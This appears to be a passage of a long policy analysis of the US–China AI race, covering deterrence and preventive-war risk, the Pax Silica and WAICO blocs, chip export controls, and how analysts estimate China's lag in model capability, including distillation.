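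Kreps also hopes that AGI would help governments understand each other. Before ordering a blockade, for example, a president could ask it how the blockade would affect the other country's politics and how the other side would interpret it. She proposes that governments and companies run their own simulations but agree on common ways to test them and report the results. If Washington and Beijing received similar forecasts, each would have a better idea of what the other expected.

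In Kreps's argument, speed helps only if the race is also fairly open. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results, computing power and energy use, even if the models stay secret. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer if both were open, but either might gain by hiding its progress while the other did not. China in particular might decide that secrecy gives it an edge.

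She also concedes that shared forecasts could lead both governments into the same error. A more basic problem is that in the bargaining model of preventive war, neither side misunderstands the other. If test results proved to Chinese leaders that in six months an American system would be able to find all their submarines, they would no longer be guessing, but they would have a much stronger reason to act at once. Openness would calm them only if it revealed a smaller threat than they had feared.

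In 2025, Kreps expected full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away. That estimate now looks far too long. In the same collection, Miles Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On Kreps's theory, a shorter wait should help keep the peace. But the openness she asks for has not kept pace, since much of what matters most happens inside companies, so the world may get a quick race without the openness that was supposed to make it safe.

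### Is a close race safer?

The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, argues that the world may be safer if neither country is far ahead. ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* (2026) estimates that China is seven months behind the United States, or 2.7% in model performance, and calls this essentially parity. It draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, which were used in war only when one country had them. Once the Soviet Union caught up, fear of mutual destruction kept both sides from using them, and the two rivals later agreed on rules to stop the weapons from spreading. Near-equality in AI could likewise lead the United States and China to accept common rules, because neither could expect to dictate them.

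This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding. If the monopolist is the likelier attacker, a race that never produces a monopoly avoids the more dangerous case. Fearon also sees a common interest the United States and China could act on. AI might help terrorists make biological weapons, which would threaten both countries, much as the spread of nuclear weapons threatened both superpowers.

The nuclear history only partly fits the institute's account. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Both held back because even a few surviving Soviet missiles could have killed millions of Americans. That supports Fearon's view that vulnerability matters more than parity. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the institute cites as a product of superpower cooperation, was founded in 1957, long before the Soviet arsenal matched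 the American one.

A seven-month gap in AI is also less stable than a balance between missile forces. Two countries with 1,000 warheads each remain roughly equal if one builds ten more. But if AI research starts to speed itself up, a government that thought it was level with its rival might discover it was losing. The institute itself warns that effective rules may come only after a major AI crisis.

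### What frightened governments might do

Goldstein and Salib see two possibilities for nuclear deterrence. If AGI leaves it intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens it, governments will take extreme steps to keep their ability to retaliate, and the world will become more dangerous whoever is ahead.

They give several examples of such steps. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch, so a drone assassination could leave the country briefly unable to respond. To prevent this, Washington might give more people the power to launch. Other governments might build "dead hand" systems, which fire automatically unless someone regularly sends a signal to stop them. A weak state could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile where it sits, perhaps triggering a nuclear winter, a catastrophic disruption of the climate. This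 threat would work even against a perfect missile shield because it doesn't require launching a missile.

All these measures make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, and a government might adopt them in response to a nonexistent danger. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A Chinese president who wrongly thought that American AI had located his submarines might disperse his missiles or put them on high alert, which American commanders could mistake for preparation to attack. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely but accepts that in an intense crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. He thinks governments should reduce this risk by making their forces harder to destroy.

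Frightened nuclear powers have usually built more weapons. After the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, Russian leaders worried that American defences might one day stop their missiles. Russia responded in part by developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. This was expensive and made the world no safer, but Russia did not attack the United States.

Russia also had plenty of time, and did not present Poseidon publicly until 2018. An AI breakthrough might give a government only months to respond. Safer remedies, such as building more submarines, take years, while a leader can delegate launch authority or raise the alert level within days. Fearon may be right that every new threat to a deterrent has a countermeasure, but there could still be a dangerous interval before the countermeasure is ready.

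### Peace between the great powers, but smaller wars

Nuclear weapons may prevent a general war but still allow smaller ones. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* traces the idea to the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely but limited aggression more likely. If both sides are confident that nobody will use nuclear weapons over a minor dispute, they are less afraid to fight over it.

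AI could make this worse. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with AGI might easily win proxy wars where its rivals would never risk a nuclear exchange. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. If China won the AI race, the United States could still protect its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers in conventional fighting. Attackers have to cross open ground, or in Taiwan's case open water, where better sensors and cheap drones can find them. He makes an important exception for surprise. If China got AI-guided targeting first, it might disable American ships and bases in the region at the start of an invasion, before the United States could disperse or protect them.

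Taiwan matters too much to both countries for a war there to be an ordinary proxy war. Both would bid high in Fearon's auction, and the United States may bid even higher because it needs Taiwan's chips. These high bids would make it harder for either side to back down once fighting had begun.

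## The view that the race will divide countries into technology blocs

Nearly all countries will buy AI from the United States or China. Some analysts expect these purchases to realign international partnerships well before any war, and think this has begun. The United States launched Pax Silica, a pact of partner countries on AI and its supply chain, in December 2025. China founded a rival organisation seven months later. Yu (2026) suggests in *Tech blocs of the new Cold War* that these competing "international AI ecosystems" could matter more than export controls.

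There is some historical evidence that realignment is more likely than war. American and Chinese forces have not fought each other since the Korean War ended in 1953, whereas countries join or leave defence pacts every few years. Finland joined NATO in 2023, Sweden followed in 2024, and Russia and North Korea signed a mutual-defence treaty the same year. But these changes grew out of Russia's war in Ukraine and had nothing to do with chips, and a country can change its AI supplier without changing its defence commitments.

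### How AI can tie one country to another

A supplier has influence over a customer if it can cut off something the customer cannot quickly replace, such as advanced chips. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports that both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and that the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence.

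A country cut off from new chips would fall behind gradually, because the chips it already has would keep working. Suppose a fifth of its original chips wear out each year, while other countries double their stock every year. Two years after the cutoff, it would have 60% of its original computing power, and the others would have four times theirs.

Cloud services tie a country more closely to its supplier. A ministry that rents computing power from a foreign company could lose access within a day, and moving its data and software to another provider might take years.

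How much control a developer keeps over an AI model depends largely on whether it publishes the weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and the developer cannot take it back, though it can withhold the next version. Users of a closed model send every request to the developer's servers and need its continued permission. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Such a scheme would also let Washington exclude countries it does not trust.

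Technical standards also tie countries to one side, but less visibly. If a country designs its safety tests and data formats around one side's systems, its companies have to redo that work before they can switch.

Minerals give China leverage even over America's partners. China mines about 60% of the world's rare earths, processes 90% and makes 94% of permanent magnets, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. A country may therefore need both American chips for its data centres and Chinese magnets for its factories.

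Of the technology ties between countries, shared military systems come closest to an alliance. NATO bought a version of the Maven targeting system in 2025, and armies that share such software have to share data and trust one another's networks. But these ties can end while the alliance survives. The United States expelled Turkey from its F-35 fighter programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and Turkey stayed in NATO.

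Economic dependence is also a poor guide to which side a country will take in a war. Many European countries relied on Russian gas for decades, then armed Ukraine against Russia in 2022. Australia agreed with the United States and Britain in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, even though China was its largest trading partner. Defying a major trading partner risks economic losses, but governments that feared for their security have often accepted that risk.

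### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Seven countries signed the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in January 2026 and India in February. Others, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the European Union, had signed by the end of a second summit in June. By August there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. A wider group of 35 had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, which mostly expresses a desire to cooperate.

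Pax Silica's founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, contains few firm commitments. It sets no quotas, deadlines or penalties. The signers "encourage" joint projects and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also seek to build data centres and networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". NATO's members, by contrast, agree in their treaty that an armed attack on one "shall be considered an attack against them all".

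On 15 November 2026, ten members also signed the San Francisco Declaration. It defines the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, including ports, power supplies and communications networks, and calls this protection a "shared endeavor". It also proposes five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and AI security. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". This vigilance is against theft, sabotage and hostile control of supply chains. The declaration would not oblige Japan to do anything if someone attacked Singapore, although its wording sounds like that of an alliance.

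The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan did not sign in San Francisco. The State Department called the meeting a founders' retreat, so their absence may mean little. The signatories could also be starting to form an inner circle that accepts stricter rules than the rest.

The nearest precedent is CoCom, a Cold War committee through which Western governments agreed on lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries. Nearly all its members already belonged to NATO or had a defence treaty with the United States, so CoCom built on existing alliances rather than creating new ones. Pax Silica also includes countries with no such treaty, such as India and Singapore. If AI cooperation can lead to new military alliances, they will probably involve countries like these.

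### The letter about choosing sides

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement (CNA, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*). American officials wrote in the draft that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and warned that a country could not combine Pax Silica with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that its purpose was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

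A country expelled from Pax Silica would lose some shared investment opportunities, which is a weak threat by itself. The stronger threat, which the draft did not need to state, is that Washington could deny the country licences for American chips.

The response was muted. The State Department would not discuss what it called "purportedly leaked" documents. China's embassy in Washington said such actions would "only stifle global AI advances", according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. On 9 November, Alekeyev (2026) wrote in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* that Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both groups, had made no public comment and was still working with both. The State Department had still not sent the letter.

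The other 34 recipients were not known to have joined China's organisation, so obeying the letter would not have required them to give anything up at the time. For them, the letter was mainly a warning not to join later. If they stay out, it will be hard to tell whether the warning worked or they were never interested.

Kazakhstan has good reasons to want both the United States and China as partners. An American developer is helping to build a data-centre complex there, for which the government plans 100,000 AI chips and $10 billion of investment. RUSI notes that Kazakhstan's two main national-language models use weights published by the American company Meta. According to Alekeyev, Kazakhstan also launched a language model with the Chinese company 01.AI, while its teachers use OpenAI's products. Kazakhstan has gone furthest in joining both AI camps, but it has no military alliance with the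 United States or China. Its mutual-defence treaty is with Russia and several other former Soviet republics.

### China's organisation and its open models

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) grew from 29 members to 38 in about a month, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South" (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

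China mainly offers technology that other countries can adapt and run themselves. Xi has promoted Chinese open-weight models, which are free to download. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all of these places went to the other 37 members of WAICO, each would get about 27 a year.

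The political offer may be more attractive. In a paper for the United Nations in July, China argued that countries have the right to "independently choose their paths" in digital technology. That message appeals to a government that has just read about Washington's letter. In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Beijing gave up nothing by inviting the United States, and a refusal would make Washington look like the side that wanted separate camps.

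WAICO has the more formal legal basis of the two groups, an international agreement. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China's legislature ratified it in November. WAICO's stated aims, such as making AI safe and fair, require little of anyone. Washington's pact is non-binding, but Washington, unlike Beijing, wants members to be exclusive.

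China can distribute models more easily than hardware. Bhandari, a researcher at the think tank Carnegie India, argues in *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026) that American export controls have left Chinese firms too short of chips to supply markets like India. Beijing is also considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models, according to CNA. For now, many countries will probably run free Chinese models on American chips, and so depend on both China and the United States.

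### American rules that reach into other countries

In mid-November 2026, just after the San Francisco signing, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese firms from renting American chips in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that since 19 November, shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have required American licences. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

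Under the rule, Washington will have a say in who uses data centres in these countries. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage, because a Malaysian firm building a data centre in Johor has to wait for a licence and an American competitor there does not. Malaysia could end up with as many chips but less control over them.

China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead.

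The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and aims to get allies to adopt the same limits. The United States cannot cut off the equipment alone because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and Japanese companies make other essential tools. China was ASML's largest market in 2024.

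The bill would therefore burden the Netherlands and Japan more than Pax Silica does, because their companies would have to give up valuable sales. China might also retaliate against both countries. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the bill's restrictions would probably be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both sides then suspended their measures under a truce that runs until 10 January 2027. Similar controls on rare earths would hurt Dutch and Japanese factories as well as American ones.

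### The Gulf, Singapore, India and the European Union

The Gulf states have moved quickly toward American technology. Qatar and the UAE signed both the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations. The UAE's delegation to the June summit included the AI company G42 and the investment firm MGX, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Bahrain signed the AI opportunity statement without being a Pax Silica member. But Bhandari reports American worries that the UAE is also working more with China on AI.

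Security promises in the Gulf have had other causes. In 2025, weeks after an Israeli air strike on Doha, Qatar's capital, President Trump declared in an executive order that the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own security. The order is weaker than a treaty because a later president can revoke it, but it promises far more military help than anything in Pax Silica.

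Singapore shows how little Pax Silica protects its members from American controls. A founder of the pact, it signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the new licence requirement for chips took effect there. The requirement also applies to Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO. Washington may approve Singapore's applications more readily, but the rule itself gives Singapore no visible advantage for siding with the United States. Singapore lets US warships use its naval base, though it has no mutual-defence treaty with the United States.

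India signed Pax Silica at the end of an AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. A year earlier, the Biden administration had put India in a second tier of countries that needed licences for advanced chips, a scheme the Trump administration scrapped in May 2025. Bhandari thinks the promise of access to chips helped make Pax Silica attractive, because India gets much of its AI computing power from Nvidia and Google chips. He also expects India to keep hedging against a crippling dependence on the United States, and to limit Chinese technology only for its own reasons.

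The New Delhi summit also produced a declaration on AI cooperation, which the United States, China, Russia, Iran and the EU all signed, according to MeriTalk, an American technology news site. It was non-binding, so it proves little about how they will behave, but governments in two closed blocs would not usually sign a joint declaration on the technology that divides them.

The European Union is trying to depend less on all other countries. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration in June, soon after a "Technological Sovereignty Package" that included measures to strengthen Europe's chip supply (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Commission argues that the two policies support each other, but some member states are less sure. France has been the most vocal in defending European sovereignty, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare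 (*SUA își avertizează aliații din „Pax Silica”*).

Most EU countries are also in NATO, so they can rely on American military protection while trying to depend less on American cloud companies. India does almost the opposite, buying American chips and avoiding military alliances. If technology determined alliances, both positions would be hard to maintain.

### Five ways it could turn out

The draft letter is consistent with a future of two blocs, in which countries buy, regulate and build AI within one camp and lose access to the other. Membership is not yet broad enough for that. Even if every EU country counted as a member of Pax Silica, the August totals would leave more than half of the world's countries in neither group. Two real blocs would also require members to turn down attractive offers from the other side, which few have had to do so far.

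Chatham House, a British think tank, expects a more fragmented industry. It argues that rising defence budgets, closer ties between technology companies and armed forces, and governments' desire for self-reliance could make AI multipolar. Military spending would give smaller developers guaranteed customers, much as American defence contracts once helped to build Silicon Valley. A fall in AI investment could also help them by shifting attention from the most advanced models to cheaper ones that are good enough. Countries could then compete to find uses for AI and spread it through their economies, even without matching the leaders' best systems.

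Chatham House admits this is speculative. The argument is strongest if being a year or two behind does not matter much. If AI begins to speed up AI research, "good enough" systems could go out of date very quickly, and countries without huge data centres would need the leaders more than ever. By 2029 Europe or India may well have strong military AI companies that still train their models on American chips.

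Many middle powers are already hedging between the US and China. This works as long as each superpower would rather share a customer than lose it. Kazakhstan can bargain because it has minerals that Washington wants and a border with China. A country with less to offer might gain nothing by threatening to go elsewhere. If both superpowers demanded and enforced exclusivity, hedging would become much harder for everyone.

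A more extreme strategy, sometimes called a "Vassal's Wager", is to pick one superpower and hope it wins. The bet succeeds only if the patron gets superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war on the way. Suppose the chances are 60%, 70% and 90%, each assuming the earlier conditions hold; the bet then succeeds about 38% of the time. Even in those cases, the smaller country could not make its all-powerful patron keep its promises, which is the commitment problem from the theory of preventive war. But refusing to choose a patron would not protect it from superintelligence either, so a weak country might reasonably take the bet.

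Finally, the United States and China could reach their own understanding, and other countries would have to adjust. Trump told Fox News in November that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. According to CNA, he also said he and Xi would work together on moderate AI safety rules. The Dutch and Japanese governments have to consider this before they restrict their companies' sales to China at America's request, because American companies could win that business in the next US–China deal.

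Hedging between the United States and China seems the most likely course through 2029 for countries without an American defence treaty. It needs no new institutions, and neither superpower has yet punished it severely. America's treaty allies will probably rely on American chips while arguing with Washington about how much trade with China to give up.

### How to tell a change of alliance from a change of supplier

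If the sorting of countries by technology becomes a realignment of alliances, it should show up in military commitments.

| Where to look | A change of supplier | A change of alliance, or a strong sign of one |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | A country joins Pax Silica or WAICO, or leaves one for the other | It signs a mutual-defence treaty with the United States or China, or withdraws from one |
| Territory | It lets a foreign company build a data centre | It invites one power's combat forces to stay, or expels them |
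| Armed forces | It buys AI software for finding targets | It sets up a joint command and war plans with the seller |
| A crisis over Taiwan | It stops selling equipment to one side | It sends forces, or refuses to help a treaty partner that one side has attacked |

New bases and joint commands would be much stronger evidence than a chip contract that a lasting change in alliances may be coming, though they would not count as such a change themselves.

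AI would also have to cause the change. The connection would be clear if Washington refused a treaty ally access to advanced chips and the ally then left the treaty, citing that refusal.

A change has to last a year to count, so it must take effect by the end of 2028. NATO's treaty and the American treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines all require a year's notice to leave, so a government that wanted to withdraw formally would have to give notice by the end of 2027. Joining can also be slow. Finland became a NATO member about 11 months after it applied, but Sweden, which applied on the same day, needed nearly 22.

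## How far apart the United States and China are, and how analysts measure it

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead in AI. Two months later President Trump said the lead was at least a year. Estimates this far apart usually measure different things, and a government that relies on the wrong one could badly misjudge how much time it has.

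The risk of war depends as much on whether the gap is growing or shrinking as on its size. If one country has a wide and stable lead, power is not shifting between them, so neither gains much by fighting now instead of later. If the gap is closing, the leader may be tempted to act while it is still ahead. A sudden jump by the leader gives the country behind a reason to hurry. Power can shift even when the lag is constant, because seven months of progress is a bigger difference in capability when progress is faster.

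### Five races

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes RAND's AI pentathlon, a list of five events in the US–China competition taken from 2025 work by Kahl and Mitre and by Predd. The first three are the races to build AGI, adopt AI across the economy and gain military power from it. The fourth is dominating the global AI ecosystem, meaning the chips, models and services that other countries depend on. The fifth is avoiding a race to the bottom on safety that ends in a disaster, which the two countries would probably win or lose together.

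Jackson also borrows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's distinction between a sprint to build advanced AI and a marathon to put it to use. The country that gains most after subtracting losses from AI accidents and disruption wins the marathon. For example, one country might start using advanced AI a year before the other. If both gain 10 units a year from it, but the first loses 4 units a year to accidents and the second loses 2, each will have a net gain of 24 units after the first country's fourth year. The second will lead from then on.

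A government that saw the contest this way would have little reason to fight over who wins the sprint. But one that expected the sprint to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage would not be reassured, because the winner might stop others from competing in the marathon.

### Is China trying to reach superintelligence first?

Some researchers doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence China was trying to get there first, and that talk of a race could start one.

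The technology analyst Paul Triolo makes a similar case in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He traces the American story of a winner-takes-all race to two groups. One wanted to make AI safer by controlling who could get chips, and came to see China as the main target. The other, in government and Washington think tanks, looked for "choke points" in China's access to technology. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have pushed to promote American AI and hold back Chinese competitors. These companies may sincerely fear what China would do with AGI, but they also profit if their rivals can't buy chips.

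Triolo says that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. American officials disagree. The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as firms tied to the Chinese military, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary first published by Fortune.

The evidence on whether China's government is racing to build superintelligence is mixed. According to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, regulators have told new data-centre projects that received state money to use only Chinese AI chips. This helps Chinese chipmakers but slows AI development, so it is an odd choice for a government in a hurry. But China's main intelligence service has reportedly made evading American controls on AI technology a national priority. Among Chinese companies, Alibaba's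 chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

Most likely, several Chinese companies are racing while the state mainly wants an AI industry that stays close to the frontier and doesn't depend on America. That could change if Chinese leaders came to share the American view that the two countries are in a race. Triolo thinks the main danger is that either government will believe the other is ahead.

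### Turning a test score into months

Most estimates of the gap in model capability start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, using a statistical method that estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. This allows it to compare models that took different tests. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

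Analysts can convert a model's score into a lag by comparing its release date with those of the American models that scored just below and just above it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), used early test results to give Kimi K3 a preliminary score of about 155.5 on Epoch's index. That score falls between those of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in early February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which followed in early March. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The better estimate is 5.3 months, because Kimi K3's score was much closer to that of GPT-5.3-Codex.

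The same method gives a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking. More than half of the index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 does very well. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 came first in a contest where people judge web pages built by models. But on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%.

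All these figures are backward-looking because they compare Kimi K3 with American models that had already been released and that it could match. A forward-looking estimate projects when a Chinese model will equal the best American one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a limited release. scaling01 estimates its score at about 161, which is 5.5 points above Kimi K3's. Moonshot's scores have been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would need nearly five more months to catch up, which would be about eight months after Mythos Preview's release. scaling01 gets 8.6 months by using a fitted trend line instead.

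| How to measure Kimi K3's or China's lag | Months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch's index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch's index, trend lines | 6.1 |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 |
| Time for Moonshot to match Mythos Preview | 8.6 |
| Time for China's overall trend to match Mythos Preview | 11 |
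| The same, counting from when Anthropic's staff first had Mythos | 12.4 |

The last row starts on 24 February, when Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic. So correct calculations can put the same Chinese model six weeks or a year behind. Epoch's index is a better guide to general capability than the Artificial Analysis one, but it is also imprecise. The 90% range for Kimi K3's score is about 4.3 points wide, equivalent to three and a half months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace.

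### Easy tests, public tests and misleading percentages

Some tests no longer separate the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a set of advanced school mathematics problems, and Mythos Preview scored 95%. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 42% on a private test of rewriting programs in another computer language, while Mythos Preview scored 80%.

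Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, more easily for public tests than for private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber skills, it matched an American model from February 2026, a lag of four months.

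Cyber skills probably matter more in war than web design skills. British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so about 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten tries, but the network had no active defenders.

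Percentages can be even more misleading than months. The Next Web (2026) reported a Stanford finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%. ISS African Futures' claim of near-parity probably rests on the same figure. The figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, and where the top American model led by 1,503 points to 1,464 in March. A 39-point lead on Arena means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every score would leave people's preferences the same but reduce the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%.

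### A wobbling gap

It is hard to see a clear trend in how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. In April 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2 was six months behind in June and Kimi K3 about five in July, though these estimates do not all use the same measure. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, concluded that China had caught up. But thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which would make it an ordinary step forward. It probably looked like a bigger step because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models, as scaling01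 suggests.

By November the US lead looked wider again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index while Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, and that the lag could grow to nine months. The original Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Moonshot's score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, not because the models had got worse. Only scores from the same version of the index are comparable.

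In September Trump told reporters that the United States was leading "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was explaining why he did not want to share the technology with China. His former AI adviser David Sacks had put the lead at "six to nine months", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

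The lowest figure in Trump's range is defensible if he meant the time China would need to match America's best unreleased model. It is too high for the models people can use, and no public evidence supports two years. He may have seen secret information, but he also had a reason to exaggerate. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) highlighted a gap of around 3%, the smallest on record. American companies that want tighter controls on China sometimes prefer small numbers too, since a narrow lead makes their case more urgent.

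### How much China gains from copying

China would be further behind if computing power were all that mattered. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The institute thinks Chinese laboratories make up about six and a half of those months through distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. The remaining gap is close to the one Epoch measures.

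A sixteen-to-one advantage is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling adds a little over three months to the American lead. If China cut the ratio to eight to one, it would shorten that lead by only about three months.

The newsletter ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. Besides using distillation, a Chinese laboratory can wait a few months and buy the same specialised training data more cheaply, copy methods that have already worked in America, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following the leader saves somewhat more than six and a half months. It also adds about two months to the measured gap because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, which would make the real lag about nine months.

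A competing explanation is that Chinese engineers get more out of each chip. ChinaTalk doubts this, because American researchers have more chips for experiments and can copy any Chinese techniques that become public. But evidence on distillation is scarce, and nobody has tested whether China could build a frontier model without access to American ones. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and large-scale distillation. It competes with those laboratories and wants stricter controls, so its account deserves some skepticism.

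The obvious test may now be starting, because Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning from users and try to detect people who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data reaching distillers by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%.

These defences work less well for coding. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see every action, so a Chinese company can train on those actions without seeing the model's reasoning. Chinese companies also seem to copy coding abilities more than any others. Of the 16 million Chinese exchanges that Anthropic described in February, about 13 million came from a MiniMax campaign that focused on coding agents. In September Anthropic described an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges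 aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Because AI research is largely software work, a copied coding model could also help China build the next model itself.

If the defences hold, the gap could grow from about seven months towards 13 without any new American breakthrough. Many people in Washington would welcome that, but in the model of preventive war it would also make Chinese leaders more pessimistic about waiting.

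### Chips and computing power

Compute affects how many copies of a model a country can run as well as how good the model is. This is why RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected the United States to keep an important advantage even as Chinese models matched American ones that year. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The unit is convenient but leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which can matter just as much.

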